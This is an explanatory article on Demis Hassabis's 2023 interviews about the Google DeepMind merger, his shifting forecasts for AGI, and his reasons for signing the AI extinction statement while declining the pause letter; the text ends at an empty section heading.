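# Demis Hassabis's 2023 interviews on AI risk and AGI

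## What was Hassabis's position in 2023, and where did he speak?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the new division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's rival chatbot, ChatGPT, had been public for less than five months, and Hassabis now had to produce a competitor for Google. Over the rest of the year interviewers also asked him when machines might match human intelligence, how dangerous that would be and what governments should do about it. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

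### Games, proteins and chatbots

At 12, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, according to TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). He later designed video games, earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself so that those that earn a reward become more likely. Its early program for the computer game Breakout played millions of times and received a reward whenever it scored. AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, first studied human play and then played millions of games against itself, giving more weight to the decisions that tended to win. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one. TIME reported that forecasters had not expected a machine to manage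 that for another decade.

AlphaFold, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein's function depends partly on its shape, and biologists often needed years of laboratory work to determine a single one. By 2022 AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel prize for the work in 2024, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

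Chatbots use a different technique, the large language model, which learns by guessing the next word in an enormous amount of human-written text. Each wrong guess slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and after enough corrections it can continue almost any passage plausibly. It answers a question by producing a likely reply, word by word, and nothing in that basic procedure checks whether the reply is true. When Hassabis asked such models for the key papers in a scientific field, they produced believable but invented titles and attached the names of the field's most famous people.

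Developers improved these models largely by scaling, or using more computing power and data while keeping the basic design the same. DeepMind contributed to this too, with a study called Chinchilla that its researchers published in early 2022. Chinchilla showed that many leading models had wasted computing power because they were, roughly speaking, too big for the amount of text they were trained on. It also explained how to train a more capable model with the same computing power.

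Hassabis's goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In July 2023 he told Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge and host of its podcast Decoder, that AGI is a system that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks "out of the box" and "basically has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" (Patel, 2023, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*). Journalists who reported on him that year used other definitions. Fortune (2023) defined AGI as a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human. The broadcaster CNBC, in a report that also ran as NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, defined it as AI that surpasses humans at every task imaginable. CNBC's definition is much more demanding than Hassabis's, so a date he gave for reaching one does not apply to the other.

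### The TIME interview and the merger

TIME published its interview with Hassabis on 12 January 2023, three months before the merger. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) that they spoke in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis's warning was therefore not a reaction to a competitor's success. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, referring to an old Facebook motto. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he compared some of his peers to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

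DeepMind's own record was more mixed. Its Chinchilla paper showed every developer how to build stronger models. Hassabis told TIME that the company's ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, and that one reason for going ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". People in a race reason that holding back protects nobody if others already have the knowledge. But DeepMind was then keeping its own chatbot, Sparrow, from the public while it worked on features such as citing sources. Hassabis also expected that AI companies might soon have to publish less freely because "freeloaders", some of them nation states, read everyone's research and contributed none.

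The same article discussed who controlled DeepMind. The company had spent years negotiating with Alphabet for a legal structure that would keep any single corporation from controlling its AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis did not deny the attempt but played down any worry about the arrangement that remained. Google had reportedly promised an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind. When TIME asked whether the board existed, Hassabis said that was "all confidential".

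The merger then moved DeepMind from a separate company under Alphabet into Google. On Decoder, Patel suggested that Google had combined its two laboratories in response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's use of the technology in its search engine, Bing. Hassabis agreed with the timeline but called the connection indirect. He said Google had always let its research groups grow separately, with DeepMind assigned to pursue AGI and scientific discovery while Brain worked closer to products. By the time ChatGPT appeared, he said, DeepMind, OpenAI and the younger company Anthropic all had language models of "roughly the same" capability. They were therefore surprised by the public's appetite for the technology rather than by the technology itself, and he thought this was true of OpenAI as well.

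Hassabis said that reception confirmed what people in the field had felt for two or three years, that AI had matured enough to move from the laboratory into products. Product work takes more engineering and far more computing power. Even a company of Google's size has to choose which projects to back, so it made little sense for two groups to duplicate each other's efforts. He also denied that Pichai had simply ordered the change, and described a discussion among the leaders of the groups concerned.

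The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because if the public's response to a rival's product persuaded Google's leaders that it was time for products, then the rival's product prompted the change. A February interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ supports this reading. Hassabis admitted that his "research soul" was disappointed at how inelegant the solution to language had turned out to be, yet Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, reported that DeepMind was already working on a competitor to ChatGPT, so the turn towards chatbots had begun before the merger.

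His claim that the laboratories were evenly matched is harder to judge because it concerned models that Google had not released. Google launched its Gemini models a year after ChatGPT. In Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, the journalist Casey Newton saw the version then available to the public as an answer to GPT-3.5, which was by then OpenAI's older model. A stronger Gemini version was due the next year. This is only weak evidence against Hassabis, since a product is not a laboratory's best work, but it leaves his claim resting mostly on his word.

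Hassabis presented the merger as a small change in practice. He told Patel that an applied team at DeepMind had already contributed to hundreds of Google launches, and that one early project had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by nearly 30 percent. While planning the merger, the two sides had listed each group's top ten breakthroughs, and he thought the lists together covered 80 or 90 percent of what modern AI is built on. Patel had heard reports of a culture clash, but Hassabis called the process "surprisingly smooth" and expected a single organisation by the end of the summer.

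### The interviews

The table lists the main interviews of 2023, including the two that came before the merger.

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Occasion | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | TIME, Billy Perrigo | Conversation of November 2022 | Caution in AI development, publishing research, control of DeepMind |
| February | NZZ, Ruth Fulterer | DeepMind's work on a rival to ChatGPT | Language models, AlphaFold |
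| 2 May | Wall Street Journal, Christopher Mims | Future of Everything Festival, New York | Pace of progress, arrival of AGI |
| 26 June | Wired, Will Knight | Gemini in development | Gemini and its debt to AlphaGo |
| 10 July | Decoder, Nilay Patel | First months of Google DeepMind | The merger, products, AGI, open-source models, risk |
| 11 July | The Ezra Klein Show, Ezra Klein | Episode on AI for science | AlphaFold, other scientific uses of AI |
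| 24 October | The Guardian | Run-up to the UK government's AI Safety Summit | AI risk beside climate change, international oversight |
| 31 October | CNBC, Arjun Kharpal | Day before the summit | Kinds of risk, the charge of lobbying for self-serving rules, China |
| 6 December | Platformer, Casey Newton (with Pichai) | Launch of Gemini | What Gemini can do, planning, the next models |

The occasion strongly influenced what Hassabis talked about. In June and December he had a product to promote, and in the last week of October he was speaking to a government that was about to host other governments. Press coverage sharpened the contrast. Reports of the May festival, such as Fox Business' *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here*, led with his forecast. BGR's *Here’s why Google thinks its Gemini AI will surpass ChatGPT* (2023) focused on his confidence, in the Wired interview,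 that Gemini would beat OpenAI's GPT-4. Four months later, headlines featured his comparison of AI with the climate crisis, as in DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023). Each article, read alone, would have given a different impression of him. A shift of emphasis from one interview to the next is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind. The Decoder conversation is the best check, because it ran for an hour and covered both products and dangers.

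### AlphaFold and the Ezra Klein episode

Ezra Klein, a columnist at The New York Times, invited Hassabis onto the episode *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has* to explain how AlphaFold works, what else such systems could solve and what "an alternative pathway for A.I. development" might look like. In the episode notes, Klein wrote that attention and money had poured into chatbots since ChatGPT, and he called chatbots "hilarious and eerie and at times dangerous". He asked what would happen if developers built systems to solve humanity's most vexing problems rather than to mimic humans. His main example was AlphaFold, but he also mentioned DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind had spun off.

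Klein also had a political version of that alternative in mind. He suggested to Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the same summer that governments might create their own AI models for things the public wants "that don't have a business model".

Hassabis shared much of Klein's enthusiasm. On Decoder, Patel said chatbots had caught on because they do things ordinary people can do, whereas nobody had ever expected to fold a protein by hand. Hassabis agreed and argued, while admitting he was biased, that AlphaFold had done more unequivocal good than anything else in AI so far. As evidence, he said that a million biologists and medical researchers had used it, including nearly every biologist in the world, and that every big pharmaceutical company had too. In May he had made a similar case to the US President's science advisers. The slides of his talk (Hassabis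 (2023), in *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery*) present DeepMind's game-playing programs as the foundation for its scientific ones.

The argument is good but incomplete. The Nobel committee later endorsed the science, and few people in 2023 could name another AI system that had brought so much benefit and drawn so little complaint. But a million users measures adoption, not how many treatments resulted. Hassabis seems to have recognized this gap. In his August 2026 message to staff, he wrote that it was "time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world", by which he meant curing diseases like cancer. The connection between the work on games and the work on proteins is also looser than he presented it in his slides. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, rather than by playing against itself, as AlphaGo had.

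Hassabis also used AlphaFold as an example of careful release. Before publishing its database of structures, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts, including biologists, bioethicists and biosecurity specialists. Hassabis told Patel that they overwhelmingly concluded the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that DeepMind made small changes to which structures it released. That kind of review is feasible when a system does one thing that a small group of experts understands, but it is much less clear whom to consult about a model that can attempt almost anything.

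Hassabis saw chatbots and scientific systems as complementary, whereas Klein had framed them as a choice. He expected planning, reasoning and reinforcement learning to return in the next wave of AI and be combined with language models. A central model would take a request in ordinary language, pass it to a specialised tool such as a chess or protein-folding program, and report the answer. He placed this on the "critical path" to AGI and thought that building assistants for Google's users would advance the same abilities that AGI needs. Gemini was to be a step in that direction. CMSWire, citing the Wired interview, reported that it would draw on techniques from AlphaGo.

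This rebuts the charge that chatbots are a distraction from science, but it is a weaker argument for AGI. AlphaFold is a narrow system that produced its benefits without general intelligence, so on its own it supports Klein's alternative at least as well as it supports AGI, which Hassabis had been working towards since 2010.

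## When did he expect AGI, and on what grounds?

In two forecasts in 2023, Hassabis treated AGI as possible within about ten years. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. His argument about what stood in the way had barely changed, so the shorter timeline needs explaining.

### The forecasts of May and July 2023

On 2 May, at the Wall Street Journal's festival in New York, Hassabis called recent progress "pretty incredible". He saw no reason for it to slow down and thought it might speed up. "I think we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away," he said of AGI. Bove (2023) reported the remark the next day in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* and correctly dated it to Tuesday. Fox Business dated it to Thursday, although its photo caption gives the date as 2 May.

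Read literally, "just a few years" meant about 2026 and "within a decade" meant by 2033, but he committed to neither date because he qualified the sentence with "could" and "maybe". He more firmly expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", but such a system could still fall well short of AGI as he defined it.

On Decoder in July, Nilay Patel asked Hassabis when he expected AGI. Hassabis said he would "not be surprised if we approach something like AGI" in the next decade. He agreed when Patel promised to come back in ten years and check, so by "the next decade" he meant the ten years to 2033, not the 2030s.

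This forecast was more cautious than the one in May. Hassabis spoke of approaching something like AGI, not reaching it, and no longer said "few years". A person can also be unsurprised by an event they think less likely than not. In the same exchange he said he would not be surprised if current techniques hit a wall, whereas in May he had seen no reason for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind in ten weeks, but it seems more likely that he already had doubts in May, which came out in the long interview but not in the quoted lines from the festival.

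### Scaling or breakthroughs

He told Patel he could not be more exact because the date depends on how many big breakthroughs AGI still needs beyond scaling existing methods. Scaling is largely engineering, and a laboratory with enough money and chips can plan for it. Breakthroughs are harder, take longer and cannot be scheduled. "If you knew the answer before you started it, then that's not research," he said.

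Nobody knew whether AGI mostly required more scaling or new ideas. Researchers could watch trends and judge the quality of the ideas they were working on, but over the next five to ten years existing methods might either keep improving or give diminishing returns, which would show that the field needed new ideas. Hassabis called this an empirical question and said he was "kind of agnostic" about it. He argued that a laboratory in that position should push both scaling and exploratory research as hard as it can and judge them by their results.

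Early in 2024, in *Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis about extending the scaling curve to see where it leads. Developers can often predict a large model's training loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next piece of text, from much smaller models. Hassabis said that the abilities people care about, such as mathematics, do not always follow the loss. He added that engineers have to adjust the recipe at every new size, which requires results from the sizes in between. He thought a tenfold increase was about the most a developer should attempt from one generation to the next. A laboratory therefore has to build each expensive generation to find out whether scaling still works.

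In the same conversation he said that about half of Google DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into invention, and his "loose betting" was that AGI would need both. Both use the same computing power, because researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale before they know whether it is any good.

This is sound advice for a rich laboratory but weak grounds for a date. Hassabis never said how many breakthroughs were missing or how long each might take, so the argument fits five years or thirty as well as it fits ten. The ten-year figure seems to have come partly from an older plan. He told Dwarkesh Patel that DeepMind's founders had conceived the company in 2010 as a 20-year project, ending in 2030, and that he believed it was on track, though he joked that 20-year projects are usually always 20 years away. He declined to give a specific number, although his co-founder Shane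 Legg had named 2028, and said only that AGI-like systems within the next decade would not surprise him.

A schedule drawn up before large language models existed is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it helps explain why 2030 comes up so often in his later forecasts.

### What the models of 2023 lacked

Hassabis was more specific about what AI still lacked than about when AGI would arrive. "I think we know what's missing," he told Nilay Patel, and listed planning, reasoning and memory.

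Hassabis took game-playing programs as his example of planning. AlphaGo picked out a few promising moves, followed each through the likely replies, and sometimes changed its choice after looking further ahead. He imagined a language model doing something similar by drafting an answer, looking for faults and revising it.

Hassabis wanted to add search to a large language model, expecting the model to supply an understanding of the world and the search to supply the plan. A system that understands a game better needs to search less, as the figures he gave Dwarkesh Patel illustrate. A traditional chess program may examine millions of positions before it moves. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go, examines tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster perhaps a few hundred. He described large models as a "necessary, but probably insufficient" part of AGI.

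Hassabis acknowledged that goals are harder to specify outside games. In Go the rules determine who has won, so the program always has a clear goal. Few real tasks come with a score, so someone has to state the goal broadly enough to cover many situations and exactly enough to point the system in the right direction. He thought researchers could usually do this for scientific problems, but he did not claim to have a general method.

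Hassabis wanted an assistant to remember what its user had told it a hundred conversations earlier. He meant more by "memory" than a longer context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once.

Tool use, in which a central model calls other programs for specialised jobs, could cover some of the remaining gaps. For example, a chatbot could check its claims with a search engine before answering. Hassabis thought chatbots needed such tools to be reliable. DeepMind's experiments with its chatbot Sparrow suggested that developers could make a model perhaps ten times better at sticking to facts and rules, but that this sometimes made it less lucid or creative.

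These gaps were also why he said product work and AGI research belonged together. An assistant that organises a trip has to plan, reason about conflicting demands and remember what its user likes. Hassabis saw a "really neat feedback loop" between products and research, because millions of users also provide a test that no laboratory can set up. Researchers' internal measures may show steady improvement and still be wrong, so they need confirmation from outside the laboratory.

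This view was convenient for Hassabis, whose employer had just asked him for products, and it does not cover all product work. When Google launched Gemini, it advertised a 40 percent cut in the waiting time for AI answers in its search engine, an improvement that helps Google a good deal but contributes very little to AGI. But Hassabis later supported the main point. In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, he said he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it came "maybe 10 years later". Chatbots had made the technology commercial and started a race. If he is right about the ten years, pursuing products brought AGI considerably closer.

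### Gemini

Gemini was the first large test of these ideas. In June 2023, Hassabis told Wired that it would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the amazing language capabilities" of large models, as BGR reported. He also promised "some new innovations that are going to be pretty interesting". The system was still months from completion, and Wired estimated that it would probably cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

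Technology sites added more detail. BGR explained that AlphaGo had relied on reinforcement learning and on tree search, which explores branching sequences of possible moves, and suggested that these techniques could produce a serious competitor to ChatGPT. Maruccia wrote in *DeepMind CEO says that Google's next AI system called Gemini will outshine* that Gemini would have advanced abilities "such as planning or problem solving". Hassabis's own phrase, "some of the strengths", was less specific, and the published quotations do not tie any technique to Gemini's first version.

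Google announced Gemini on 6 December in three sizes. Nano ran on a phone, and Google immediately added Pro to its chatbot, Bard, in more than 170 countries and territories. Ultra, the largest, was not yet available to the public. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reports that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 widely used tests. It scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. Google had trained the models on images, sound and video as well as text from the start, instead of joining separate systems afterwards.

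In the announcement, Google advertised the new Bard as better at "reasoning, planning, understanding and more", but Hassabis listed planning and memory among the advances his team was working on for future versions. When Casey Newton of Platformer asked whether Gemini could power agents that make reservations, Hassabis said his team was thinking "very heavily" about it and told him to "watch this space". Pichai added, "But those are innovations to come." Hassabis described handling images and sound as a prerequisite for agents, because an agent has to take in its surroundings before it can act in them.

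Newton also asked whether Gemini had abilities that earlier models lacked. Hassabis said he thought some would appear and that looking for them was partly why they were testing Ultra. He expected Gemini 2.0 to need both more scaling, which he said had "a lot more juice left", and research on planning and longer context windows. He called these "critical capabilities that current systems don't have" and said AGI-level systems would require them.

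The first release delivered the language half of the June promise but little of the AlphaGo half. Two parts of the release came closer to the AlphaGo half. Ultra's MMLU score depended on a new procedure, similar to what Hassabis had described on Decoder, that let the model reason more carefully about hard questions instead of using its first answer. Google also used a specialised version of Gemini to build AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests. It estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85 percent of human competitors, compared with nearly half for the original AlphaCode. Neither the procedure nor AlphaCode 2 was in the public version of Bard that day. A few months later, Hassabis confirmed the gap when he told Dwarkesh Patel that planning of AlphaZero's kind was "kind of missing from our current large models".

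He was right about the method early on, though. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to work through a problem before they answer, and this is now standard in the strongest systems.

Google gave safety as the main reason for holding Ultra back. Outside specialists were red-teaming it, trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour so that Google could fix it before release. Google also wanted to refine the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Selected customers, developers and safety experts would try it before a wider release early in 2024. Hassabis described this period to Newton as a kind of beta, meant for safety checks "but also to see how else it can be fine-tuned". The delay therefore served both safety and quality, and outsiders cannot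 tell how much each contributed to it. It did follow the principle that a developer should test its most capable model longest.

### How the date moved

The table converts his forecasts into calendar years. Hassabis attached no percentage to any of them.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | About 2026 | 2033 |
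| July 2023 | No surprise if something like AGI came "in the next decade" | None given | 2033 |
| Early 2024 | No surprise if AGI-like systems came within a decade | None given | 2034 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | None given | 2031 |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner; 2030, give or take a year | 2029 | 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 | 2029 |

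At a London briefing in March 2025, Hassabis said that many of the missing capabilities would come to the fore over the next five to ten years and that the field would move towards AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"*. This was a weaker claim than the headlines made, since moving towards AGI is not the same as achieving it. He added that "we've still got quite a lot of research work to go", as quoted in *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* on The Decoder, a news site unrelated to Nilay Patel's podcast. In June he was more definite about the early end of that range, telling an interviewer that an era of "maximum human flourishing" built on AGI would begin in 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported.

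Between 2023 and 2025, the outer end of Hassabis's estimate for AGI moved from 2033 to 2035. AGI was still up to ten years away, which was the point of Patel's joke about the car executives. The near end of the estimate also moved later, from "a few years" to at least five.

Hassabis's estimate of the time left until AGI finally shortened in 2026. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In May he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but regarded 2029 as possible. He told the Stanford audience that week that it was a few years away, around 2030 "plus or minus a year".

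The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal profile. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes Hassabis saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", and calculates that his forecast means 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala also notes that other outlets had reported longer timelines from his January and February appearances, so his forecasts through early 2026 varied more than a table suggests.

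Between March 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis moved the latest date in his forecast range six years earlier and the earliest date two years earlier, so the main change was that he became less confident in the later dates. Every forecast before October allowed for 2030, the end of DeepMind's original 20-year plan, but the October range ends before then.

His main reason was agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. He told Axios that agents were "really happening now" and that people could already imagine how useful they would be a year later. He was also growing more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. At Stanford he said that agents and tool use had become genuinely useful that year, and that several things he had thought were "a bit further out" were now coming together. Coding agents were also making engineers much more productive, which he called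 "soft self-improvement". This is a better argument than he had in 2023, because he could point to abilities he had earlier described as missing and to a way they might speed up further research.

It does not fully account for the October forecast, for which the reports give little new technical evidence. 澎湃新闻 links the forecast to progress at Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs and which raised $2.1 billion in May. But funding for drug discovery does not show that general intelligence is near, and drug candidates would show at most that specialised systems work. Hassabis also had a motive to sound urgent. He admitted to Axios that some of his language that month had been "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was referring to terms such as "foothills of the singularity", not to the date, but his admission is still a reason to give his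 technical arguments more weight than his phrasing.

Of the abilities on Hassabis's 2023 list, current models have reasoning and tool use, and as agents they can plan and finish long pieces of work. Memory is the weakest. Many assistants can store notes about their users and take in far more text at once than before, but Hassabis also wanted systems that keep learning from experience after their developers have trained them. In January 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that this problem "has not been cracked yet" (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). He was also still pursuing both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force", as quoted in Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology.

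By October his criteria for AGI went beyond the 2023 list. He held that AGI, unlike existing models, would think consistently and come up with original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Wall Street Journal profile. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

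## Why did he sign the extinction statement while building AGI?

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after saying that AGI might be just a few years away, Hassabis signed a public warning about human extinction from AI, while continuing to build AGI. Nilay Patel asked him about this on Decoder in July, and years later Hassabis gave his biographer a rather different reason for signing.

### The statement of 30 May 2023

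The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* quoted the preface, in which the centre explained that people were discussing many risks from AI but could still find it difficult to raise the most severe ones. The centre hoped a short statement would help.

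That day, Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions AI professors from Chinese universities and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk* pointed out that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was absent. So was Gary Marcus, who had just asked the US Senate for more regulation of AI, so not signing did not always mean a lack of concern.

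The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it. It compares the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for although few people think either is likely to wipe out humanity. Someone who signed was therefore agreeing that the risk should be a priority, and could still think extinction improbable.

### What he said in July 2023

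Hassabis took roughly that position on Decoder six weeks later. "I don't think it's likely," he told Patel, then broke off to say that he did not know the timescale. He never said what "it" was, but he probably meant extinction or something close to it, since Patel had just asked about the statement. Hassabis said that the systems of 2023 were "nowhere near that now" and that the next few years' systems would not be close either.

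Hassabis said he signed because the technology was accelerating and he did not want people to start thinking about the danger "on the eve" of it. He wanted to use the next five or ten years for research and for discussion with governments, academics and civil society. For research, he mainly had evaluations in mind. Researchers had suggested plenty of good tests, but he thought these were still mostly theoretical. He wanted practical tests, so that people would know a model that passed was reliable and safe in particular ways. This was difficult partly because nobody had rigorously defined the properties to test for, and he noted that many of the terms lacked a proper definition even for the human brain.

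This argument holds even if the probability of disaster is low, as long as the research takes years and nobody can hurry it at the end. But it fits awkwardly with his forecast in May. If AGI could arrive in just a few years, and the danger comes with AGI, then the danger could be just a few years away too.

### What he told his biographer

The later account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026. Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

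Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought "long and hard" about signing the statement and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. "We have no idea what the percentage chance is," he said, but it was "nonzero". He named LeCun as one of the people he was answering. He thought the statement had worked because anyone who used LeCun's name to dismiss the safety debate would now hear that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis took it seriously.

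On Decoder in July, Hassabis named no opponent and talked about time for research. That reason and the one he later gave Mallaby may well both have been true in May 2023. But by the time he spoke to Mallaby, he had also argued publicly with LeCun over regulation, which could have changed what he remembered. The Decoder interview is therefore better evidence of what he was thinking when he signed.

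His description of the risk also sounds different. In July he said it was not likely. Later he told Mallaby, "I suspect the risk is significant," though he expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". The two statements are compatible, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, for example, is unlikely but still far higher than anyone would accept when flying.

Hassabis's "not likely" is hard to reconcile with his having no idea of the percentage, because someone with no idea could not say that the chance was below half. Presumably he did have a rough sense of it, somewhere between zero and 50 percent, and declined to narrow it down. That range covers most of what people in the field disagree about. In July 2026 he wrote that "even the experts disagree" about what will happen. This annoyed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply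 appears in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, because the experts disagree over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5 percent or at least 50. Someone who believes it is 5 percent might defend carrying on carefully for the sake of the benefits, but that defence is very hard to make at 50 percent. Without a number from Hassabis, outsiders cannot tell whether his conduct fits his beliefs.

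His optimism was also conditional. In the July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that the technical risks were manageable only if people gave themselves "the time and space" to deal with them properly, and that neither AI researchers nor society at large was doing so.

### Why he refused the pause letter

Two months before the extinction statement, Hassabis had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Altman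 and Amodei did not sign the letter either.

Hassabis's reasons come from Mallaby, so they too are recollections. Hassabis asked who would have paused and who would have monitored the pause. He argued that a pause by the signatories alone would have been useless, because the whole world, including China, needed to take part.

His third reason was that a pause might have made things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium in which companies kept improving chips and data centres. When it ended, a talented programmer in their parents' garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. He said the race in 2023 was already "insane", but it had only a few leaders, who all knew each other, whereas after a long moratorium safety would depend on "random actors".

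The Future of Life Institute had already answered much of this on 31 March 2023 in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*. Its staff pointed out that very few organisations could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. Monitors could set a limit on the total computation used in a training run, a rough measure of a model's power, and the letter also asked for authorities to track large pools of computing power. The staff suspected that the laboratories wanted a pause themselves but felt too much competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. They cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for continuing.

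The strongest part of this reply is that few organisations were involved, a fact Hassabis also relied on. He thought a pause would spoil a race among a few people who know each other. But a pause is also easiest to arrange when there are few competitors, and it gets harder with each new one. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, three of the people whose agreement mattered most, all refused.

The garage argument is weak against a six-month pause. If a given sum of money buys twice as much computing power every two years, it buys about a fifth more after six months and 32 times as much after ten years. Even a home computer 32 times as fast would not replace the thousands of specialised chips that trained GPT-4, although better algorithms would close some of the gap. Hassabis could have made a stronger argument from the institute's own staff, who admitted that the coordination they wanted would "undoubtedly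 take longer than 6 months". A short pause would have ended before the rules were ready, and a pause long enough to finish them would have let more hardware build up. The harm from that buildup would depend on whether governments were tracking the hardware by then, and in 2023 none had a system for doing so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, also refused to sign, which Mallaby sees as some support for Hassabis. The support is thin, because the two men agreed on hardly anything except that a pause by a few willing laboratories would not achieve much. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted governments to shut frontier development down, by force if necessary.

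Hassabis has not opposed a pause in principle. He has talked about a "middle zone" shortly before AGI in which developers might stop and try to prove mathematically how their systems behave. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." New Savanna (2026) objected that this was easy to say when nobody expected the others to join, and quoted Hassabis as adding that a pause is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He had made the same objection to the pause letter, so his conditions for a pause had changed less than his tone.

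In July he went a little further and suggested that a new American standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* described this as a call for a potential "mandated pause", which is stronger than what he wrote. The researcher Aaron Scher doubted that such a body could enact, verify and enforce a slowdown. Hassabis had asked supporters of the pause letter much the same questions.

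### Three kinds of risk

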